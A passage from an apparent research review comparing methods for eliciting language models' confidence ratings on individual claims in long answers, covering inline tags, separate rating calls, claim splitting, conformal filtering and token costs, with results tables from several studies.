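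The result agrees with the same study's finding for short answers. When the models answered a trivia question and stated their confidence in the same reply, the AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Those figures are also based on few errors, nine and eight respectively.

### Untrained models in the training studies

Small untrained models do much worse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of iterative tagging, where the text is fixed, the untrained Llama's ratings had a rank correlation with truth of only 0.01 to 0.09, depending on the question set, and the untrained Gemma's had one of 0.24 to 0.36.

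In their main results, Liu and Wang report that an untrained Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.54 on FactBench (a set of realistic user requests), 0.59 on LongFact and 0.69 on biographies. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the words in each claim. The model never stated a number, so these results don't measure self-rating. Their nearest equivalent to a prompted model is the version with only the initial fine-tuning, which writes its own confidences. Its AUROC was 0.56 on FactBench, 0.66 on LongFact and 0.62 on biographies. This version had already learned from corrected ratings, so a prompt alone is unlikely to do much better with the same model.

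Even the full training brought the AUROC to just 0.67 or so on each set. The pilot's was 0.884, and the difference could come from the model, the number of claims or the method of checking.

Liu and colleagues' results for untrained models concern something else again. These models expressed doubt in words, without tags. A second language model rated how decisive each sentence sounded, from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared that with the model's agreement over 20 further answers. For an answer with $L$ sentences, the score is

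$$F=1-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}|e_l-g_l|$$

where $e_l$ is the confidence that sentence $l$ expresses and $g_l$ is the agreement. The final score averages $F$ evenly over the range of agreement that the model shows, so that the many answers with high agreement don't dominate. Averaged over ten datasets, it was 0.54 for Qwen3-8B, 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.66 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.70 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The last three had a prompt that told them to hedge when unsure.

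According to the paper, random or constant confidence scores 0.5. This holds for a model that always sounds certain, if its agreement ranges from 0 to 1. But a model that always expressed 0.5 confidence would be off by only 0.25 on average, so it would score 0.75 on one-sentence answers. A score of 0.70 is therefore weak evidence that the hedges followed the model's agreement at all, and it doesn't show whether they followed the truth.

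### Do earlier ratings distort later ones?

A model that rates its statements while writing them can see its earlier ratings, so after three sentences rated 9 it might give the next one a 9 mainly because that fits the pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested whether earlier scores influenced later ones by hiding the earlier scores from their trained Llama-3-8B during iterative tagging on WildHallucinations.

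| Training | Earlier scores | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Visible | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| GRPO | Hidden | 0.081 | 0.044 | 0.43 |
| DPO | Visible | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| DPO | Hidden | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.52 |

Every measure got worse when the earlier scores were hidden. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an earlier score acts as an anchor that helps the model focus on the current sentence, and they recommend leaving the scores visible. Elsewhere in the paper, they conclude that earlier scores don't affect later ones. The test contradicts this, because hiding the earlier scores changed the results.

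There is good reason to doubt that the result carries over to untrained models. The model was trained on text in which every earlier sentence had a score, so the unfamiliarity of text without scores could by itself explain the drop. This explanation wouldn't apply to an untrained model, which was never trained to work with scored text.

A trained model's earlier scores are also informative. If it gave low scores to the first sentences about an obscure subject, the next sentence is more likely to be false too. An untrained Llama's scores are almost unrelated to the truth, so they would be a poor guide for later scores, but the model could still copy them. Even in the trained model, access to earlier scores may improve the ranking of subjects more than the ranking of sentences within an answer.

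The hidden version may have left out earlier sentences as well as the scores. Zhang and colleagues describe it as including the question, the previous sentence and the current one. If it left out everything before those sentences, the missing text could explain part of the drop.

Changing the earlier scores would be more informative than hiding them, because any difference in the later ratings would have to come from the scores. One could give an untrained model the first three Lovelace sentences, once with a 10 after each and once with a 3, and compare its ratings of the last sentence.

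### Does asking for ratings change the answer?

A model that has to rate each statement might leave out facts it would rate low, or write shorter, simpler sentences. The list format clearly changes the answer, but the evidence about tags in prose is indirect.

Zhang and colleagues compared their trained Llama models with the original. The original's answers averaged 134 words and a truth grade of 0.72, while the trained models' answers averaged 131 to 134 words and a grade of 0.73 or 0.74. This is good evidence that the training did little harm to the answers. It doesn't isolate the effect of asking for ratings, which would require the same untrained model to answer the same questions with and without the request.

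Asking models to express their confidence while they write may lower accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' results, accuracy was lower with MetaFaith, a prompt that asks the model to reflect on its confidence and hedge accordingly, than without it (28% versus 31% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 51% versus 55% for Qwen3-8B). But MetaFaith asks for hedges in words, and the paper's appendix describes the same system prompt for the results with and without it, so it is unclear what differed between them.

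In Liu and Wang's study, by contrast, the share of true claims in biographies rose from 46% for the original model to 52% after the initial fine-tuning for the list format. Both the training and the way of obtaining the claims changed, since a separate program extracted the claims from the original model's prose, while the fine-tuned model listed its own.

None of these comparisons measures how the request alone changes an untrained model's prose. Such changes matter for interpreting the ratings as well as the text. If the request led a model to leave out Lovelace's children and her place of death, the answer would improve by losing both errors, but it would have no false claims left for measuring discrimination. If the request removed only the error that the model was less sure of, the AUROC could fall even though the answer had fewer errors.

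## How well do models rate the claims of an answer that is already finished?

When a model rates a claim in a finished answer, it can use the sentences after the claim as well as those before it. Most of the evidence concerns atomic claims, so the answer has to be split into these first. The model can split the answer and rate the claims in a single reply, or it can rate the claims after the split, either in separate calls or together as a numbered list. With separate calls or a list, the researcher also has to decide whether to show the model the passage the claims came from.

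### What splitting can lose

Suppose the Lovelace answer had contained this sentence about her translation of Menabrea's article:

> Her notes to it, published in 1843, contain what many historians call the first computer program.

A careless split might reduce the claim "Many historians say that Ada Lovelace's notes on the Analytical Engine contain the first computer program" to "The notes contain the first computer program". The shorter version doesn't identify the notes. It also omits "Many historians say", which turns a report of an opinion into a disputed claim that the answer never made. Even claim 8 in the original list of ten, "The notes describe a way of computing Bernoulli numbers", doesn't identify the notes as Lovelace's.

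The damage from a careless split depends on what else the model has in front of it when it rates the claim.

| How the model rates the careless claim | What the prompt contains | What the model can recover |
|---|---|---|
| While splitting | The whole answer | The referent and the qualification |
| In its own call | Only the claim | Neither |
| In its own call, with the subject | The claim and "Ada Lovelace" | Probably the referent |
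| In its own call, with the passage | The claim and the whole answer | Both |
| In a numbered list | All the claims | Probably the referent, from the other claims |
| In a numbered list, with the passage | All the claims and the whole answer | Both |

The passage also has the drawback of presenting every claim as true, including the false ones. A model might treat "She died in Paris" as evidence that Lovelace died there.

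*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses a strict format that is meant to keep each claim's referent clear. Each claim must start with a named person or thing in square brackets, followed by one fact in a second pair, and the prompt forbids vague subjects such as "she" or "they". The format doesn't ensure that claims keep their qualifications. The prompt also asks for the smallest possible claims. In its example, a sentence about the actress Jennifer Coolidge yields "has received several accolades" as well as separate claims about a Golden Globe and two Emmys, although the first follows from the others. Vague claims like this are usually true and easy to rate highly, so they can raise AUROC even if the model can't recognise a wrong date.

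There is little data on how often splitting an answer into claims goes wrong. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports an error rate of 6.4% on 30 hand-picked samples, but this figure combines missing claims, claims split too finely and wrong truth labels. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* that some claims may be impossible to separate from their context.

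The methods also differ in the number of calls they need. For an answer with 25 claims, splitting the answer and rating its claims together takes one call, splitting it first and then rating the claims as a list takes two, and splitting it first and then rating each claim separately takes 26.

### GPT-4's ratings as a filter

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 split its own answers into claims and rate them in one reply, then removed the claims with the lowest ratings. They prompted it for small, independent claims, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The prompt gives "the earth is round" as an example of a 1 and uses 0 for claims that are "very obscure or difficult for anyone to know", such as the birthday of someone who isn't notable.

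This scale mixes confidence with obscurity. Few people know that Ada Lovelace had three children, so a model that follows the prompt could give that claim a low score even if its confidence in the claim is high. It is also unclear what score a model should give a claim it classifies as false.

The filter keeps every claim with a score of at least $t$, and GPT-4 merges the remaining claims into prose. To choose $t$, Mohri and Hashimoto use answers whose claims they have already checked. For each answer $i$, they find $r_i$, the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true. In the earlier example, Format Y rated the eight true Lovelace claims 0.95 and the two false ones 0.7, so a threshold just above 0.7 removes only the errors. Format X rated every claim 0.8, so any threshold high enough to remove the errors removes all the claims.

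With $n$ checked answers and a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$, the threshold for new answers is the $k$-th smallest of the $r_i$, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

For $n=49$ and $\alpha=0.2$, $k$ is 40. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its $r$ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 50 when all 50 values are sorted. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the 40th smallest of the other 49, and if it is, the filtered answer contains no false claims.

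This guarantee holds even if the ratings are random, but better ratings let the filter keep more true claims. The test is harsh in one respect, because $r_i$ depends entirely on the highest-rated false claim in the answer. If Format Y had rated one of its errors 0.97, the filter would have had to delete all ten claims to remove it.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on 50 biographies, 50 answers to Natural Questions (real queries typed into Google) and 50 solutions to mathematics problems. They checked the claims by hand, counting opinions as acceptable and unverifiable claims as false. They compared GPT-4's self-ratings with frequency, which is how many of five other GPT-4 answers supported a claim.

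Filtering claims by frequency raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, filtering removed a quarter of the claims and raised the share of answers with no false claims by about 15 percentage points. In mathematics, it removed a tenth of the claims and raised the share by about 15 points. Each set had only 50 answers, so a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

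The paper shows the self-rating results only as curves. It says both methods balance removing errors and keeping content reasonably well, but calls the frequency results particularly promising. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two methods, because the frequency method used self-ratings to break ties. Ties are common with only five extra answers, so the self-ratings probably contributed to the frequency results.

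### One pass against separate calls

Jiang and colleagues tested both ways of rating on the same kinds of answers. They took 100 subjects from the FActScore biographies and 100 from PopQA, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B write five answers about each. Each model split its own answers into claims and merged them into one list without duplicates. This gave over 2,000 claims on average for each combination of model and question set. GPT-4-Turbo then judged the claims against Wikipedia, and the researchers dropped those it labelled subjective.

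They call their one-pass method "in-line", although the model splits a finished answer into claims rather than writing a new one. They adapted the prompt from Mohri and Hashimoto and kept its scale, which runs from obscure to obvious.

Their separate-call prompt contains the claim and the name of its subject, but not the source passage. It asks how likely the information is to be correct and offers six phrases with percentages, from "No chance" (0%) to "Almost certain" (100%) in steps of 20 points. The model must reply with only a phrase.

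They also estimated P(True) without token probabilities, by asking the model ten times whether each claim was true or false and counting the "True" replies. Once an answer has been split into 25 claims, this takes 250 calls.

| Questions | Model | AUROC, one pass (0–1 score) | AUROC, separate calls (phrase) | AUROC, P(True) from ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.748 | 0.609 |
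| Biographies | GPT-4 | 0.540 | 0.701 | 0.756 |
| Biographies | Llama-3-70B | 0.536 | 0.675 | 0.580 |
| PopQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.508 | 0.623 | 0.614 |
| PopQA | GPT-4 | 0.499 | 0.640 | 0.642 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-70B | 0.568 | 0.663 | 0.572 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 0.536 | 0.536 | – |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4 | 0.674 | 0.452 | – |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3-70B | 0.539 | 0.465 | – |

On biographies and PopQA, the one-pass scores were little better than guessing, and separate calls raised AUROC by 0.10 to 0.21. Each of these tests seems to have included hundreds of false claims, so a few badly rated claims can't explain the gap. Agreement across five sampled answers still beat all of these self-ratings, with an AUROC of at least 0.80 on biographies.

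Jiang and colleagues conclude that splitting an answer into claims and rating them in the same prompt makes the ratings worse. That may be right, but their two prompts differ in other ways too. The one-pass prompt uses a numerical scale and includes the whole passage, while the separate rating prompt uses six phrases and includes only the subject's name. The meaning of the scale also changes, which could matter a lot, because a model can follow the one-pass prompt correctly and still give a low score to an obscure claim that it can identify as true. Putting the six phrases into the one-pass prompt would show how much of the gap comes from the scale.

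On Natural Questions, by contrast, GPT-4 did better in one pass, with an AUROC of 0.674 compared with 0.452 in separate calls. In the separate calls, false claims tended to get slightly higher ratings than true ones. For GPT-3.5, the paper reports identical values for the two methods on both of its measures, which looks like a copying error.

Jiang and colleagues trust these labels less because the judge more often rejected true claims. Random label errors can pull AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it. The errors may, however, have been related to the ratings. For example, the model could rate a commonplace fact "Almost certain" while the judge labels it "false" because the Wikipedia page doesn't mention it.

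The prompt's wording may also explain part of the decline from biographies to the other two sets. It introduces the claim as "some possible information about a person", which suits biographies but not the films and places in PopQA or most Google searches. The paper gives no other version of the prompt, so the researchers may have used this wording for all three sets.

P(True) was better than the phrases for GPT-4 on biographies, but worse for the other two models. Counting ten replies is less informative when a model gives the same reply to a claim every time, because each claim then scores either 0 or 1. If a model always replied "True" to 90% of the true claims and 68% of the false ones, and always "False" to the rest, its AUROC would be (0.90 + 0.32)/2 = 0.61, even if it was much more confident in some of those replies than in others.

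Such coarse ratings can still be useful to a reader who only wants to check a few claims. The paper's second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve for false claims, is roughly the average share of flagged claims that are false as the reader works up from the lowest-rated claim. For GPT-4 on PopQA, it was 0.585 with P(True) and 0.415 with the phrases, although the two had almost the same AUROC. When GPT-4 called a claim false, it was right more often than its AUROC would suggest.

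### Separate ratings from three small models

*Atomic Calibration* puts each claim in a separate call and compares a written rating with P(True) read from token probabilities. GPT-4o splits the answers into claims, so differences in the models' splitting ability can't affect the results. The rating prompt includes the topic and asks for a number from 0 to 10.

The table shows the results for three open models from 2023 and 2024, with the P(True) prompt that also includes the topic.

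| Questions | Model | ECE, 0–10 rating | AUROC, 0–10 rating | ECE, P(True) | AUROC, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 0.711 | 35.5% | 0.745 |
| Biographies | Mistral-7B | 44.5% | 0.650 | 24.8% | 0.775 |
| Biographies | Qwen2-7B | 41.5% | 0.642 | 26.5% | 0.755 |
| LongFact | Llama-3-8B | 3.5% | 0.669 | 11.9% | 0.744 |
| LongFact | Mistral-7B | 10.0% | 0.679 | 15.7% | 0.753 |
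| LongFact | Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 0.626 | 13.9% | 0.779 |
| WildHallucinations | Llama-3-8B | 5.3% | 0.798 | 12.5% | 0.835 |
| WildHallucinations | Mistral-7B | 19.7% | 0.681 | 20.6% | 0.798 |
| WildHallucinations | Qwen2-7B | 8.2% | 0.704 | 17.2% | 0.812 |

Qwen2's ratings were much better calibrated on LongFact than on biographies, but they were no better at separating true claims from false ones. Its ECE fell from 41.5% on biographies to 3.5% on LongFact, while its AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.642 to 0.626. ECE probably fell because far more of its LongFact claims were true, which matched its tendency to give high ratings. Llama's LongFact ratings had the same low ECE, yet a false claim would outrank a true one about a third of the time.

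On biographies, all three models did worse than if they had rated every claim 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the share of true claims. Their 0–10 ratings scored between 0.29 and 0.43, and their P(True) between 0.26 and 0.36. Larger models from the same families had much lower calibration errors on biographies, though their ratings still separated true claims from false ones only moderately well.

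The share of false claims in these biographies may be higher than the earlier estimate of 37% to 42%, which would make high ratings even less appropriate. An appendix to the paper reports average factuality scores of 40% to 50% for the three models, implying that at least half of their biography claims were false.

P(True) had the higher AUROC in all nine comparisons, while the written rating had the lower ECE in seven. Part of the difference may come from the wording. The rating prompt defines 0 as having no confidence that the statement is true. As on Liu and colleagues' scale, a 0 could mean either that the model has no idea or that it is sure the statement is false. P(True) avoids this ambiguity because "False" is a separate reply.

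The paper also tested P(True) without the topic, which gives some direct evidence on whether context helps. Adding the topic improved AUROC in seven of the nine cases and left it unchanged in the other two. The largest gain was for Mistral on LongFact, from 0.666 to 0.753. The topic made almost no difference on biographies, probably because a well-split biography claim already names the person. ECE improved in eight of the nine cases.

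The results support giving the model enough context to identify the subject, but they don't show whether the whole passage helps more than the subject's name. The paper defines the context as either the passage or the question that produced it, while the prompt calls this context a topic and instructs the model not to judge the statement by it.

### A numbered list with reasons

Goren and colleagues put all the claims of an answer into one numbered list. For each claim, the model must write one to three sentences on why it is likely, plausible or questionable, then give a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score comes after the reason, so the model can use what it has just written. For "Ada Lovelace died in Paris", the model might write that she lived in London and then give a lower score.

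The model rates the list in a new session. The printed prompt contains no source passage, although the paper's formula for the rating includes the original question and answer. The list still supplies much of the answer's context, since the other claims show which Ada Lovelace and which notes are meant. The model can also notice contradictions between claims, such as two different years of death, but its earlier ratings and reasons can influence later ones.

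On the FActScore biographies, these ratings had an AUROC of 0.74 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The best score based on token probabilities was 0.69. P(True) scored only 0.35, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, although the same method scored 0.75 to 0.78 for the small models in *Atomic Calibration*. The paper doesn't explain this reversal. gpt-oss-120b normally reasons before it replies, so it may do poorly when the probability of "True" is read without that reasoning.

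The 0.74 is about the same as GPT-3.5's 0.748 with the six phrases, so a newer model that writes out reasons didn't obviously do better. But the two figures come from different answers and different judges. Goren and colleagues also didn't test their prompt without reasons, and they report an AUROC for only this model.

They mainly wanted to use the ratings to rewrite answers. If a claim's rating is below a chosen threshold, the model makes the claim less specific step by step until its rating is high enough, or drops it. "Ada Lovelace died in Paris" might become "Ada Lovelace died in Europe", which is true. When the model rates these vaguer versions, the prompt includes the original rating and an instruction to rate any statement that follows from the original at least as high. Separate calls lack this safeguard, so a model could rate "died in Paris" above "died in Europe".

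To measure what the rewriting loses, they estimate how far each claim narrows down the possibilities:

$$I(c)=1-\frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all things of the same type and $E_c$ is the subset that fits the claim. Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28.

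In tests on GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and two versions of Qwen3, making low-rated claims vaguer always gave a better balance between errors and retained information than deleting them. The area under the error curve was 10% to 36% smaller on biographies and 10% to 20% smaller on LongFact. This suggests that a low rating often marks a claim that is wrong only in its details. It is weaker evidence of how good the ratings are, because both methods used the same ones.

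Four sample answers in the paper help show how far to trust the numbers. The last column is the share of claims in the rewritten answer that the fact-checker couldn't support from Wikipedia.

| Answer | Model | Minimum rating | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marburg virus outbreak | gpt-oss-120b | None | 26% |
| | | 90 | 14% |
| | | 98 | 6% |
| Ice Bucket Challenge | Qwen3-30B | None | 55% |
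| | | 90 | 35% |
| | | 95 | 26% |
| George Cukor, film director | gpt-oss-20b | None | 70% |
| | | 75 | 38% |
| | | 98 | 17% |
| Darrius Heyward-Bey, American football player | Qwen3-4B | None | 59% |
| | | 95 | 46% |
| | | 99 | 18% |

In every case, a higher threshold left a smaller share of unsupported claims, so the ratings were informative. But they were far too high if read as percentages. If the ratings were calibrated, at most 5% of the claims rated above 95 would be false. In the Heyward-Bey biography, the checker couldn't support 46% of them. Even the version with a minimum rating of 99 included the claim that Oakland drafted him 14th overall, when he was the seventh pick.

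These are four hand-picked examples, and some unsupported claims may be true. The model could also have added errors in the final step, when it merged the claims into prose. Still, all eight filtered versions had more unsupported claims than their thresholds allow.

Goren and colleagues therefore also offer a way to set the threshold from checked answers, much as Mohri and Hashimoto do. The user chooses an acceptable share of false claims, and the method looks for the cut-off rating that achieved it on a sample of the same model's answers. When the sample was 30% of the questions, the error rate on the rest was usually close to the target. A user who wants at most 10% false claims might need a cut-off of 90 for one model and 99 for another.

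## Is it better to ask during the writing or afterwards?

A model that tags each claim as it writes can draw on the whole context that produced the claim, including anything the user supplied earlier in the conversation. If the user had pasted in a Byron family tree, the model could use it when rating "they had four children", while a later call containing only the claim would leave it out. Tags also add only a few tokens each.

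Asking afterwards lets the model rate a claim using the whole answer, including any later sentence that contradicts the claim. The prompts can also ask about one fact at a time, or about the same claim again in different words. This works on any fixed text, including text that another model wrote. However, it needs extra calls and may lose context that the claim depends on.

Some evidence suggests that a tag doesn't come too early to be useful. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) intervened on a model's internal activity at different points around an answer. Intervening just before the answer did not affect the confidence the model then stated, but intervening just after it did. If the same is true of sentences in a long text, a tag right after a sentence can already draw on the model's assessment of it.

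Tags may partly reflect how likely the model was to write a statement, not just how likely the statement is to be true. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) speculates that the number of correct answers affects confidence more when the confidence is obtained along with the answer than when it comes from a second query. Prose almost always has many correct next sentences, so tags might be too low for true statements that the model could easily have left out, though this is only a conjecture.

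### Two ways of rating the same sentences

Zhang and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison for long answers. They tested two prompting methods on untrained models as baselines for their training. In "Vanilla", the model tags each sentence with a rating from 0 to 10. In "Verb-Conf", a separate prompt gives the model one sentence, with the full paragraph as context, and asks for a rating on the same scale.

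| Questions | Model | Calibration error, tags | Calibration error, separate rating | Rank correlation with truth, tags | Rank correlation with truth, separate rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallucinations | Llama-3-8B | 0.060 | 0.221 | 0.091 | 0.134 |
| Biographies | Llama-3-8B | 0.241 | 0.253 | 0.012 | 0.108 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.237 | 0.221 | 0.049 | 0.183 |
| WildHallucinations | Gemma-2-9B | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.289 | 0.351 |
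| Biographies | Gemma-2-9B | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.355 | 0.395 |
| PopQA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.237 | 0.362 |

The separate ratings ranked the sentences better in all six cases, although some of the gaps are small and the paper gives no margins of error. The calibration results depend on the model. Llama's tags had a much lower calibration error than its separate ratings on WildHallucinations, but Gemma's tags had a higher error than its separate ratings on every question set.

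Llama's calibration error of 0.060 on WildHallucinations is weak evidence for tags, because the ratings in those tags were almost unrelated to the truth. Its error was about four times as high on the other two sets. A model that gave most sentences a similar rating would produce this pattern if that rating happened to be close to the average truth grade on WildHallucinations and too high on the other sets.

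Both methods in the table seem to have rated finished text, so the table probably doesn't compare rating during writing with rating afterwards. Wherever the paper names the setting for the Vanilla baseline, it is iterative tagging, which uses a fixed text. The paper labels the Gemma results this way. Its main table for Llama doesn't name the setting, but the answer-level results and calibration diagrams for the same model do. Vanilla never appears among the results for free-form tagging.

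The two methods give the model different inputs. When tagging, it has the question and the earlier sentences with their ratings, but nothing that comes later. For a separate rating, it has the whole paragraph without the earlier ratings, and an instruction to judge whether the sentence is correct. Any of these differences could explain the better ranking. The comparison by Jiang and colleagues can't show which timing is better either, since both of their methods rate finished answers.

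Asking a separate question doesn't always produce a better ranking. Zhang and colleagues also measured P(True) for each sentence, again with context. For Gemma, P(True) had a rank correlation of 0.254 on WildHallucinations and 0.310 on biographies, both lower than the tags achieved. For Llama, P(True) ranked the sentences better than either kind of written rating on all three sets.

The results also changed when Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratings and truth grades over each answer. The tags then had the higher rank correlation in four of the six cases, including all three for Gemma (0.431 against 0.357 on biographies, with much smaller gaps on the other two sets). This suggests that Gemma's tags were at least as good at showing which answers were unreliable, and that its separate ratings had an advantage only in distinguishing sentences within an answer. If so, separate ratings would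 be better for a reader who wants to find the error in one biography. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report correlations within single answers.

### Confidence before and after answering

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested timing more directly, but with questions that have a single answer. The model first estimated its chance of answering a question correctly, having been told not to solve it yet. It then answered, and in response to a third prompt estimated how likely its answer was to be correct. The questions covered factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics, with three datasets for each.

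These are the results for the two commercial models:

| Task | Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | GPT-5.4 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Factual recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Logical reasoning | GPT-5.4 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Logical reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
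| Mathematics | GPT-5.4 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Confidence ratings were usually better when models gave them after the answer. Kale also tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and their AUROC rose in every domain, by 0.02 to 0.08. Their ECE fell in 14 of 15 cases and stayed the same in the other. Many of these changes are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but they are consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The clearest exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logical reasoning, where AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

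Kale concludes that mathematics benefits most, because working through a problem reveals information that the question alone doesn't. That is plausible, but the large gain in AUROC comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the open models, AUROC rose by about 0.05 on average for factual recall and 0.03 for mathematics.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) also found better prediction after the response than before it, using a predictor trained on the internal states of Qwen3-8B. The predictor's AUROC rose from 0.785 before the response to 0.884 afterwards in one domain, and from 0.650 to 0.725 in another. Because the predictor needs training and access to the model's internals, these results show what information is available at each point, not what a prompt can elicit.

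A tag differs from Kale's "before" because it comes after its sentence, so the model can already see the statement it is rating. The closest equivalent of "before" in a long answer would be to ask the model, before it writes anything, how well it can describe Ada Lovelace's life. That rating could warn the reader about an obscure subject, but it couldn't distinguish the claim about Paris from the claim about 1852.

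Kale's results suggest that a confidence rating should follow its claim. A format that puts the number first, such as "0.9: Ada Lovelace died in Paris", makes the model rate the claim before writing it. For biographies, the factual-recall results are probably the best guide to the size of the benefit, since a biography consists mostly of recalled facts with no reasoning steps to check. On the factual-recall questions, AUROC rose by 0.04 for both commercial models.

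The calibration figures apply less well to long answers, because Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a sample. In a long answer where 90% of the claims are true, the same high ratings could be much better calibrated.

### What a fair test needs

Comparing ratings made during writing with ratings made afterwards is fair only if the model rates the same claims both times. If each method produces its own text, differences in the claims can look like differences in the ratings. In the biographies that Liu and Wang tested, 46% of the original Llama's claims were true, compared with 66% after full training. The original had the lower expected calibration error (0.124 against 0.189), which Liu and Wang attribute mainly to its lower accuracy.

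To compare the two, one could ask a model to write its answer as a list of claims with a confidence tag on each, save those ratings, and remove the tags. The same model would then rate the same claims in a new call, using the same scale and endpoint descriptions. A checker who can't see either set of ratings would label each claim once, and people would review the claims marked false. The two sets of ratings would differ only in when and how the model gave them.

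Asking afterwards can differ from asking during the writing in several ways. The later call might add the rest of the answer, hide the earlier ratings, or present the text as the user's instead of the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested the last of these directly. A good test would change one at a time. It could start by showing the model its answer up to the claim, with the earlier ratings in place, then add the later text, and then remove the ratings.

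Replaying a text this way seems to change the ratings very little. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models their own short answers again and let them write only the probability. The stated confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

Their main experiment shows why such controls matter. They kept the answers, stated confidences and labels fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. In eight of the 20 combinations, this changed whether stated confidence or token probability had the better AUROC.

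A test of timing also needs answers written without any request for ratings, because the request may change the text. The researchers could replay these answers for the model to tag, and also have it rate them afterwards. If tags did well only on the answers written with them, the request probably changed which claims the model made.

The test also needs enough false claims. By a common approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02 with 800 true claims and 200 false ones. The standard error rises to about 0.09 with 95 true claims and five false ones, which would hide most of the differences in this section. If only 5% of claims are false, finding 200 false ones takes 4,000 claims, or about 133 answers of 30 claims each. The test would need more answers than that because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

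Finally, the test should cover several current models, since Kale's results differ between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B date from 2024. A search found no 2025 or 2026 study of long answers that meets all of these conditions. The nearest is the short-answer comparison by Meyer and colleagues. AUROC was higher for DeepSeek Flash when it gave the rating with the answer (0.956 against 0.920) and for Claude Sonnet 5 when it gave the rating in a second call (0.959 against 0.937), but each model made so few errors that both gaps could be due to chance.

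### The cost for an answer of 30 claims

The estimates below assume an answer of ten sentences with three claims each. At the average sentence length in Zhang and colleagues' study, that would be about 215 words, or roughly 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The estimates also assume 150 tokens for each set of instructions, 15 for a claim and 8 for a tag. The last column compares the extra cost with the cost of writing the plain answer, assuming that an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

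| Format | Ratings | Extra calls | Extra input tokens | Extra output tokens | Extra cost relative to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag after each sentence | 10 | 0 | 150 | 80 | 0.4 |
| Answer as a list, with a tag after each claim | 30 | 0 | 150 | 390 | 1.4 |
| Split, then one list call for scores only | 30 | 2 | 1,050 | 810 | 3.4 |
| Split, then one list call with reasons | 30 | 2 | 1,050 | 2,250 | 8.2 |
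| Split, then 30 calls with only the claim | 30 | 31 | 5,400 | 510 | 5.3 |
| Split, then 30 calls with the claim and the whole answer | 30 | 31 | 14,400 | 510 | 11.3 |

Tagging each sentence is by far the cheapest method, but it gives ten ratings instead of 30. Tagging every claim costs more, mainly because of the 30 tags and partly because the list of claims is longer than the prose it replaces. If the ratings are done afterwards, splitting the answer into claims takes one call, 450 input tokens and 450 output tokens, which is more than half the cost of the scores-only method.

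The two list calls show how much the reply format matters. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) rates the claims in solutions to mathematics problems with a prompt that requests only each claim's number and score, about 12 tokens per claim. Goren and colleagues have the model repeat each claim and add its reasons. At 60 tokens per claim, their format costs more than 30 separate calls that contain only the claim, but less than 30 calls that also include the whole answer.

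Separate calls can run at the same time, so they needn't take 30 times as long, and they cost less if the provider discounts repeated input. But many current models reason before they reply, and users usually pay for that reasoning as output. If a model used 200 tokens of reasoning in each of the 30 calls, this would add 6,000 output tokens, or 20 times the length of the answer.

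## Do words work better than percentages?

Rating a claim with a phrase such as "likely" takes a model about as much computation as rating it with a number. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3, after fine-tuning, did about equally well with words and numbers. But a model that is only prompted has not had this training in matching words to probabilities. Prompts also use confidence words in different ways, so a result for one format may not hold for another.

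| Format | What the prompt provides | Example | Source of the number |
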